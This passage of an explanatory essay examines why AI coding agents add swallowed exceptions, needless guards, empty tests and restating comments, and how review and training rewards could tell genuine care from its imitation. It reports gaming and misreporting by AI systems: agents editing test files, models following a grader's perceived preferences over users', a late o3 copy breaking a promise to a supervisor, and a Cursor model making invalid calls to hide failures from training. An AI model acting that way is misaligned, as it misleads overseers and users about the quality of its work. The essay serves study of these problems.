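Like the handler in `branch_sales`, this one could later hide a real fault. But in training it seldom costs the model anything, because correct code usually raises no exceptions for it to catch. The main risk is that a test expects an error, such as one for invalid input, and the handler hides it. Suppose 10% of a model's programs would crash by mistake during testing, and in a fifth of those, carrying on would give the right results. If handlers also make 0.5% of programs fail by hiding an expected error, they raise the pass rate by 1.5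 percentage points:

*10% × 20% − 0.5% = 1.5%*

These figures are invented, but the model gains from adding handlers whenever the result is above zero. More tests that expect errors could turn the gain into a loss.

A simple grader cannot detect swallowed exceptions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal example that runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or take too long. Some rewards could favour swallowed exceptions even more. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes one that gives partial credit for valid syntax, stable execution and producing output before it requires the right answer. Under such a reward, a program that catches its own error and prints a wrong number could outscore one that crashes.

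Neither kind of grader reads comments, so this explanation fits silent fallbacks much better than comments that restate the code. But if writing a plan in comments helps a model solve problems, as it may have done for some models in Pan and colleagues' experiment, training on tests will strengthen that habit too.

### The evidence for the test explanation

The best-known version of the complaint comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), who wrote on X in October that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". Karpathy jokingly asked for signatures on a petition for better rewards, and in a follow-up post showed an absurdly cautious function for dividing one number by another.

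The posts contain no data, and the division function was a joke, not a sample of what models normally write. It is also unclear from the complaint which reward is at fault. Models could learn the same aversion to crashes from human raters who dislike them as from automatic tests.

Many programmers recognised the problem, which suggests it was common, at least in some models of the time. One reply described models inserting fake values so that a function could never fail. Another praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions.

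The timing fits the test explanation. In a December 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described training on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage developers added that year. But developers changed much else in 2025, including the products around the models.

Models rewarded for passing tests sometimes learn to pass them without solving the task. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports how often agents took shortcuts before its developers added safeguards. Agents edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases, read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. However, swallowed exceptions aren't among the problems the developers list.

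A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with tests that often require the code to raise an error and the other with tests that never do. If the argument is right, the second copy should write more silent fallbacks.

### Text, instructions and unread code

Tutorials are a plausible source of both comments and checks. Tutorial writers explain each line for beginners, and answers to interview questions often handle inputs that a real program would never receive. An earlier study found that revisions to code on Stack Overflow also tend to add exception handling. A model that imitates such text could write the padded `month_total` without being rewarded for the padding.

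Training text can't easily account for the differences between models, though. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, even OpenAI's models varied widely in how much they commented their code. These models probably learned from much of the same public code, so later training or differences in size must explain a good deal of the gap.

Instructions explain some cases. Home Assistant, for example, tells agents to use mocks. A user who asks for "robust, production-ready code" without saying which failures are possible may also get unnecessary checks.

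But agents also take needless precautions when nobody has asked for them. They did so in *ParanoiaEval*, where Luo and colleagues removed instruction files meant for AI assistants from the projects and kept the tasks brief, with no request for reassurance. The experiment doesn't rule out that the agents were following habits in the surrounding code or standing instructions built into Claude Code and Codex.

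Some programmers have told agents to let errors stop the program, and report that this only partly works. If instructions were the only cause of the habit, reversing them should remove it. But these reports are anecdotal, and agents can overlook any kind of instruction.

Uncertainty can make a redundant check reasonable from the agent's point of view. An agent that has read three of a function's 40 callers doesn't know whether the other 37 can pass `None`. Adding a one-line check is faster than reading the remaining callers, which could take several minutes.

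Luo and colleagues found that precautions fell by half when the deciding fact was available, as we would expect from this explanation. Some of the remaining precautions may have come from agents that overlooked the fact, so they aren't clear evidence of a habit that persists even when agents know the fact.

### A habit or a response to the grader?

Even if a model learned to add error handling because it was rewarded for it, the model may not be trying to please anyone. In an experiment with a boat-racing game, an AI system learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. It could do this without any concept of a score or a judge, because training had strengthened the moves that earned points.

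Two models could therefore write identical code for different reasons. Suppose both add `try`/`except` blocks because training rewarded them, and both then learn that the grader now gives higher scores to programs that stop on errors. A model with a fixed habit would keep adding the blocks, while one that added them to score well would drop them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, develops a way to measure this. The researchers define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be an evaluation, a monitor or a system that scores the model in training.

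Changing the model's belief about the grader isn't enough to show whether these traits are aimed at the grader. If a model learns that the grader likes `try`/`except`, it may conclude that users like it too and write more of it to help them. The researchers saw this in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European rule about coding style, inferred that the leadership must support it, and followed it.

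They therefore set the grader's preferences against those of users. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers defensive code while users prefer code that stops on errors. The other copy learns the reverse. If the first copy writes more defensive code than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over that of users.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The researchers taught each copy these preferences by training it on about 9,200 invented documents, including blog posts, memos and academic papers. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the conflict as a test. Half the documents described what the grader wanted, and half described what the opposing party wanted. None showed an AI model following the preferences, because the copy could then have simply imitated that model.

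The documents covered three choices of Python style:

- building a list in a single expression or with a loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching exceptions and returning a fallback, or writing code that stops when something is wrong

Besides the preferences of the grader and users, the documents described those of OpenAI's leadership and those written into fictional EU laws. The laws served as a comparison that should matter little to a coding model.

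Let *p* be the share of programs in the chosen style when the grader prefers it, and *q* the share when the opposing party prefers it. The main measure is:

*gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))*

If a model wrote defensive code 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, the gap would be ln(4) − ln(1), or about 1.39. A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a style is already so common or so rare that its share has little room to change.

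To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each version. It worked less well for the user-pleasing version on three other sets of tasks, where the average gap slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had only weakly learned to please users.

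They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model. The run included no safety training. At each stage, they trained 36 copies of the model, one for every combination of style, pair of parties and direction of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or EU law. The researchers put the probability of an increase at nearly 100% for each comparison. In comparisons without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to whatever documents they read.

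The increase was clear on the short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of 133 practice exercises that the model solved as an agent, where the probability of an increase was between 60% and 81%. Ten of the 14 sets embedded a little coding in an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report. The researchers added these because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading, so the average may overstate the increase in everyday coding.

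Later copies also mentioned the invented preferences more often in their reasoning, so better recall could explain part of the increase. The increase remained when the researchers kept only programs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but this filter left few programs from the early stage, at most 1.1% on any of the ten added sets.

Beliefs about the grader also affected more than style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

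### Results for defensive coding alone

For the o3 run, Højmark and colleagues report only an average over the three styles, so we don't know how much defensive coding contributed to the trend. The appendices contain several results for defensive coding alone.

| Models | Task | Result for defensive coding |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to please one party | Short Python tasks | Each version followed the party it was trained to please |
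| gpt-oss-120b, before and after learning to cheat on tests | Short Python tasks | Much more grader-following afterwards |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after learning to cheat on tests | Short Python tasks | More grader-following afterwards |
| Kimi K2.5, both versions | Promise-keeping task | Almost no `try`/`except`, whatever the model had learned |
| o3, early and late | Short Python tasks, with preferences stated in the prompt | Both stages followed the grader |

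The cheating models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had rewarded them for passing unit tests. They learned to edit the test files. The tests and exploits were unrelated to the invented style preferences, yet the models became more responsive to what they believed the grader wanted. Training on tests can therefore teach models to follow the grader's perceived preferences, as well as give them fixed habits.

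In the promise-keeping task, only about 1% of Kimi's reasoning about defensive coding mentioned the preferences from the documents, which shows that a model may not apply a belief even after learning it.

In the o3 test with stated preferences, the researchers also told the model to consider each party's wishes, because models often ignored the preferences otherwise. This test didn't show a consistent increase from the early stage to the late one across all three styles. The researchers suspect the later model was more likely to reason about being tested, which made its choices harder to interpret.

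The study also measured how often the o3 stages used `try`/`except` before they read any invented documents. On short Python tasks, the share was about the same at all four stages, near one end of the scale, so there is no sign that this part of the run made the habit much more common on such tasks. The model could have acquired it earlier, and simple functions offer few chances for a handler to rescue a failing program.

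### Released models and ordinary reviewers

This doesn't show that models normally write defensive code out of a belief that graders like it, because the researchers planted that belief, along with its opposite. To explain the code agents write now, we would also need to know what they already believe about their graders.

The o3 stages weren't released products, and safety training might have changed the result. The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI did release, also sided with the grader to some extent, while the original Kimi K2.5 barely did. Small differences between the invented documents could have affected these results, so comparisons before and after training are more reliable than a single model's score.

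GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had undergone safety training, was tested only with preferences stated in the prompt. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding a short label at the start of the message that hinted at a hidden bug turned both results slightly negative. Because the results changed so easily, they are weak evidence of how the model would treat a real grader.

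The experiment also didn't measure whether the error handling was needless. Its tasks allowed either style, so a model could use `try`/`except` to satisfy the grader without making the code worse. The experiment didn't cover comments, added tests or pull request descriptions.

Human reviewers appear in the experiment's documents about users, which described developers as preferring the given style and merging code written in it more often. One invented company style guide claimed that pull requests with `try`/`except` had much higher approval rates. When this kind of approval conflicted with the automated grader's preference, the o3 model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on.

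## How can genuine care be told from its imitation, in review and in training?

A reviewer needs to know whether a comment, check or test is evidence that the code is correct, whatever led the agent to add it. That depends on whether such additions are more common in correct code than in incorrect code.

### When a trait is informative

Bayes' rule gives the probability of something after new evidence. It is easiest to use here with odds:

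*odds with the trait = odds before × (share of correct changes with the trait ÷ share of incorrect changes with it)*

Suppose 80% of the changes submitted to a project are correct, so the odds that a change is correct are 4 to 1. Suppose also that 90% of the correct changes and 30% of the incorrect ones include a test for an unusual input. Such a test is three times as common among correct changes, so a change that includes one has odds of 12 to 1 of being correct, or a probability of about 92%.

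The project then adopts an agent that adds this kind of test to almost every change, and the shares rise to 95% and 93%. The ratio falls to 1.02, so a change with the test is about 80% likely to be correct, the same as before the reviewer looked.

A missing test also becomes less informative. Before the agent arrives, a change without one has odds of 4 × (10 ÷ 70), a probability of only 36%, which is a good reason to look harder. Afterward, the probability is 74%.

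Reviewers can easily overcount traits that appear together. If three traits each had a ratio of 3 and were independent, a change with all three would have odds of 108 to 1, a probability of 99%. If an agent always adds all three or none, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 92%.

A more specific trait can remain informative after the general one no longer is. Almost any change can come with a passing test, but a version of `month_total` that omits the last day of the month can't pass a test that includes an order on that day and the correct expected total.

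### One check for each trait

Each kind of superficial signal has a check that goes beyond its presence. The last column applies the checks to the padded `month_total`.

| Trait | Check | Result for the padded function |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Does it add something the code doesn't show, and is it true? | Adds nothing |
| Guard | Which input can trigger it, and is the response right? | None for the `None` check; a badly stored amount for the handler, with the wrong response |
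| Test | Does it fail when the code is broken? | Only for some faults, and not for the one present |
| Answer to an expected objection | What is the evidence? | None for the last day |

The comment `# end is the last day of the month and is included` would pass the check. It is false when the code uses `<`, so a reviewer who compares the comment with the code finds the bug.

A guard's triggering input has to be one that a real caller could send. The `except` block has such an input but still fails the check, because 0 is the wrong answer.

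Checking a test usually means breaking working code. Here the code is already broken, so the reviewer can repair it instead. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes the bug, yet the padded test passes before and after, so it never examined the last day. This one does:

```python
def test_month_total_includes_last_day():
    orders = [Order(date=date(2026, 3, 10), amount=40),
              Order(date=date(2026, 3, 20), amount=60),
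              Order(date=date(2026, 3, 31), amount=25)]
    total = month_total(orders, date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 31))
    assert total == 125
```

It fails with `<`, which gives 100, and passes with `<=`.

Where the description says the code "handles edge cases", it should list them, with an input and a result for each. An author who tried to write that list might well have thought of the last-day case.

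Real repairs can need a lot of this checking. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. One bug was an off-by-one error much like the shop's, and changing one line was enough to pass all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation, type conversion and special handling of missing values. Its version also passed all five, so the tests give no reason to keep the extra code. A reviewer would have to find an input that triggers each new check.

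This was an extreme case. Among models that passed the tests on all five attempts at the same bug, the median repair added between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model. But additions of this kind were common. Of 530 passing repairs that were much larger than necessary, GPT-5.5 classified 64.2% as adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks.

### Errors in both directions

A reviewer who finds no trigger for a guard may have missed one. The caller that triggers it may be in another repository or may not exist yet. Deleting the guard then removes real protection, while keeping it takes a little of future readers' time.

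The reviewer can often avoid the choice by asking for a guard that raises an error, though a silent fallback is still right in some places. For example, a shop's product page should probably still appear without its "you may also like" box when the recommendation service is down, because customers can buy the product without it.

Planting a fault to see whether a test fails can also mislead, even when the fault changes the result. A poor test may fail for the wrong reason, for example because it checks the exact wording of a log message, and it will then also fail when someone improves that wording. It helps to make a harmless change too and check that the test still passes.

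The size of a change is a fairly good but imperfect guide to whether its edits are necessary. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a person audited 100 of the unusually large repairs without knowing which model had written them. Of the repairs that could be judged, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. A reviewer who rejected all of these repairs for their size would have wrongly rejected about one in six.

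Training runs into the same errors, but a model sees the grader's mistakes thousands of times and adapts to them.

### Judging code without its comments

The simplest change to feedback is to strip comments from the code before an LLM judge grades it, so that they can't affect the grade. This would have removed the effect of the comment "correct code" in the experiment by Moon and colleagues.

The nearest thing to a trial is Zhu and colleagues' measure of edit size. They removed comments and formatting before comparing each repair with the buggy function, so commenting didn't affect a model's score. Three experienced developers then compared 100 pairs of working repairs and chose the one in each pair that was easier to review. When they reached a majority decision, the measure matched it 94.8% of the time. That supports the measure, but it doesn't show how hiding comments changes approval,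 or what a model trained this way would write.

An agent could respond by moving its reassurance to places the grader still reads, such as a function named `safe_month_total` or a confident error message. Useful comments would also get no credit, and the grader might mark down code that needs a comment, such as the two-second pause for the bank. A second grader could address this by checking whether each comment is true of the code and adds information.

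### Rewarding evidence from running the code

The before-and-after comparison that exposed the padded test can run automatically. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* describes a search in which an agent tries different places and ways to fix a bug. The system runs the agent's own test before and after the fix, and gives the test no credit if it passes both times.

This search solved 52.8% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight separate attempts, and took about half as many steps. The search also steered the agent away from fixes that had failed, so the rule about tests explains only part of the improvement.

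As with Leith's revert measure, any test that calls a newly added function satisfies the rule, whatever the test asserts. The rule can also penalise careful work, because when someone reorganises code without changing its behaviour, its tests should pass both before and after the change.

Stronger tests can also help during training. According to *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), penalising outputs that a detector flags as cheating causes two problems. Cheating that the detector misses still earns the full reward, so the model learns to disguise shortcuts as routine engineering, and false alarms take the reward away from valid solutions. The paper instead proposes closing loopholes in the training tasks as the model finds them. In experiments, this cut the rate of cheating from 36.9% to 0.06%, and the share of unseen tasks solved within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to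 46.7%.

Those experiments dealt with cheating on tests, not padding. The equivalent fix for swallowed exceptions would be to add tests that expect an error. These would have to be selective, because requiring an error everywhere would penalize correct fallbacks.

### Putting mutation results in the reward

Rewarding an agent for the number of tests it writes, or for the lines of code those tests run, encourages it to write tests that check nothing. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives no reward for coverage and instead rewards tests for killing mutants, which means failing when a small fault is deliberately added to the code.

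The method scores each test by the share of mutants it is the first to kill, then subtracts the average score for the set. If three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, their scores are 0.40, 0.02 and 0. The average is 0.14, so the adjusted scores are +0.26, −0.12 and −0.14. Training makes tests like the first more likely and tests like the other two less likely. A set of tests also earns a bonus unless another attempt at the same function does better with no more tests, or equally well with fewer.

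Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in this way and evaluated it on 2,126 Python functions. They compared it with the same model trained on a single score for the whole set, and with their own version of *MIST-RL* (2026), which penalises any test that kills no new mutant and caps the reward for adding more assertions.

| Training | Mutants killed | Average number of tests | Tests that passed on correct code |
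|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 2.53 | 27.6% |
| One score for the whole set | 18.9% | 3.43 | 42.0% |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 4.67 | 72.7% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 2.60 | 68.8% |

The new method killed far more mutants with fewer tests, so it reduced padding. But the last column shows that nearly a third of its tests still failed on correct code, and a reviewer who trusted those failures would reject good work. On functions from large projects such as Django, only 57.6% of its tests passed, against 85.0% for MIST-RL.

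Scoring by first kills can also undervalue the most important test. Suppose a correct version of `month_total` has ten mutants, of which the mid-month test kills eight and the test with an order on 31 March kills one more. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.1, which become +0.35 and −0.35 after subtracting the average. Training on these individual scores discourages the test that checks the last day of the month, even though including it raises the score of the whole set.

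*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* reports a trial in which an agent wrote both a fix and a test. The reward for the test depended on whether it rejected wrong fixes, including faulty variants of the agent's own fix and failed attempts from other runs. A crash didn't count as a rejection. The weights ensured that a correct fix always scored higher than an incorrect one, however good the test was. The table shows results on 270 issues left out of training.

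| What training rewarded | Issues solved on first attempt | Fixes passed by the agent's test that were correct | Correct alternative fixes the test accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct fixes only | 39.6% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| Also tests that reject wrong fixes | 40.7% | 38.4% | 72.0% |
| Also the individual assertions responsible | 43.0% | 41.7% | 78.0% |

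Rewarding correct fixes alone barely made the agent's tests more trustworthy, but rewarding the rejection of wrong fixes helped much more. The median test had no assertions before this training and 11 afterwards.

Even after the full training, most fixes that passed the agent's own test were wrong. The tests rejected 91% of mutants with the kinds of fault used in training, but only 74% of the wrong fixes that other models had produced naturally. They also rejected about one in five correct alternative fixes. Penalising individual assertions for these rejections raised acceptance from 78% to 84%, with no loss in issues solved.

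### Marking the superfluous part

Feedback more precise than a merge would identify the lines or actions that did nothing useful.

Zhu and colleagues tried a simple version with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A failed repair scored −0.2. A repair that passed the tests scored:

*0.1 − excess edit*

The excess edit is the share of the function that the model changed beyond the minimal fix. When trained only to pass the tests, the model repaired 73.5% of functions containing new kinds of bug, with an average excess of 0.189. With the penalty for size, it repaired 78.2%, and the excess fell to 0.050. On real Java bugs, the penalty reduced the average number of code tokens changed from 51.9 to 35.3, but the success rate was very low, at around 7%, with or without the penalty.

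The formula can heavily penalize careful work. A working repair with an excess of 0.35 scores −0.25, which is lower than the score for not fixing the bug. That may be acceptable when researchers have planted a bug and know that a one-word change repairs it. In an ordinary project, nobody knows the minimal fix in advance, and a necessary guard would count as excess if the tests never triggered it.

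*CROCODIL* (2026) multiplies a score for small edits by a score for passing tests, so a tiny change that achieves nothing gets no reward. An agent could still exploit either reward by adding a special case for the one date in the test. The change would be small and the test would pass, but the code would still be wrong for every month except March.

Penalising a whole run for any excess can fail because the attempts' rewards differ too little for the model to learn from. Luo and colleagues tried this penalty on needless checking, such as rerunning a test that had already passed. Their training method learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same task. When the instruction didn't specify how much to check, all the attempts in 71% of the groups got the same reward, usually because every attempt contained some excess. After 12 rounds of training, the behaviour hadn't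 improved.

This is unsurprising. Suppose a model avoids excess 70% of the time at each decision. With one decision per task, about 94% of groups of eight attempts include both attempts with excess and attempts without it. With ten decisions per task, only 3% of attempts are free of excess, and about 80% of groups contain no such attempt.

Luo and colleagues then took the point where the excess began and paired the model's needless check with a suitable alternative, such as submitting the work. Training on these pairs cut the share of runs with excess from 70.3% to 58.9% on 48 tasks from unfamiliar projects, and the median run time from 143 to 90 seconds. Pairs taken from random points reduced the share only to 67.7%. The researchers also had to include pairs in which submitting would skip a required check. They warn that rewarding the least work that passes would treat necessary checks as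 waste.

These labels came from a program that knew which checks each task required. People can supply similar labels. In the blind ratings of *ParanoiaEval* runs, Luo and colleagues also asked developers to mark any unnecessary actions. Reviewers who know less about the task than those developers did might mark a useful guard as unnecessary or fail to mark a useless one.

Cursor has used localised feedback in a released product. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company inserts a short hint at the message where the model went wrong, which changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint, for that message only. Cursor applied this to coding style, among other things, but reports no separate result for style. A hint such as "no caller can pass `None` here" could discourage one needless check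 without penalising the rest of the change. If the hint is wrong, the model learns to leave out a necessary check.

### Follow-up fixes

A reviewer's first impression matters less if training takes into account what later happens to the code. One possible signal is whether someone has to fix it.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests in popular GitHub projects for 30 days, looking for later bug fixes that edited one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each fix corrected the earlier change. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a confirmed one. A reward based on file overlap alone would therefore have penalised about five times too many changes.

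In a comparison within the same projects and period, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, with a wide margin of error (1.10 to 2.39). The study doesn't show how many of the faults involved needless checks or empty tests.

Four signals visible when a project merged a change had nearly identical distributions whether or not a fix followed, so their likelihood ratios were close to 1. Within a project, the number of commits was more informative. A change with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, perhaps because it was harder or had already needed corrections.

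If training rewards an agent for avoiding follow-up fixes, a silent fallback becomes a good strategy. A function that crashes on a damaged file may get a fix within days, while the version of `branch_sales` that returns 0 may give wrong averages for a year without anyone opening a bug report. Careful tests could lower the reward, because they expose faults that somebody then fixes.

An agent might also influence the record directly. The agent that made the original change submitted 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes, so an agent could score better by leaving its own mistakes unfixed. Cursor had a related problem when training a model on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues explain that the company at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of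 the training data.

### Early removal and code survival

Another possible signal is how long code lasts. Pham and Ghaleb found that projects later removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added and 4.10% of those that people had added. Among those removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. These medians exclude the more than 90% of functions and classes in each group that the researchers never saw removed, so they don't measure how long typical code lasts.

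The data end in mid-2025, and agents and people did different work. Agents wrote documentation and tests more often than people did, and Pham and Ghaleb suggest these may change sooner. Some early removals may also have been part of the original task.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 added lines in 215 projects and reached a different result. The study compared agents' lines with people's in the same project and gave each pull request equal weight. At any given time after the merge, lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were about 24% less likely to be modified than human-written ones.

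For Devin, which works with less supervision, the result depended on the statistical method. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that its code was modified sooner. Only three did after accounting for how often one commit changes many lines in a project. No analysis found a difference within projects.

Why code was modified matters more for training than when. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab estimate that about one in four modifications fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. A penalty for every modification would mostly fall on code that someone extended or adapted. In 14 of 20 sampled cases where Devin modified its own code, it was continuing the original task or a planned series of similar changes.

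Commit messages are a poor way to identify defects. Simple keyword rules count one commit labelled "fix" as a bug fix, although it only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written.

Rewarding code for surviving could encourage padding. A redundant guard may last for years because nobody is sure it is safe to delete, and a comment that restates the code lasts as long as the line it describes. But useful code in a busy part of the project changes often. Later outcomes are more useful when someone has worked out why the code changed, which takes time and delays the feedback.

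### Written instructions

An instruction can change an agent's behaviour without training. Zhu and colleagues asked models to fix each function "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess edit fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and every combination improved. The share of successful repairs also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

A published summary of *CROCODIL*, however, reports that models changed up to 14% more when editing code another model had written than when editing their own, and that prompting couldn't fix this. The tasks were requested changes to Rust functions, mostly given to smaller models, while Zhu and colleagues used planted bugs in Python. Both results could hold if an instruction makes edits smaller in general but models still change other code more than their own.

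Specific limits on checking also help, even at a single step. In their later experiment, Luo and colleagues placed four leading models at points where a smaller model had begun to do too much. When the instruction specified how much to check, the models chose the excessive action in 0.6% to 27.2% of samples. When it didn't, and the excessive action was running the whole test suite, they chose it in 81% to 91% of the actions that tested, checked or submitted the work.

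Each instruction can suppress useful work. An agent told to keep the original code may keep a silent fallback that it should have replaced. An agent told to run one test once will miss a fault that appears on every tenth run. Instructions also affect what an agent reports, and an agent can describe a change as minimal even when the change isn't.

A project could instead ask the agent to name the caller and input that would trigger each new guard. None of these experiments tried that, and an agent might invent an answer. But a reviewer can test a named input in a minute, whereas proving that no such input exists can mean reading all 40 callers.
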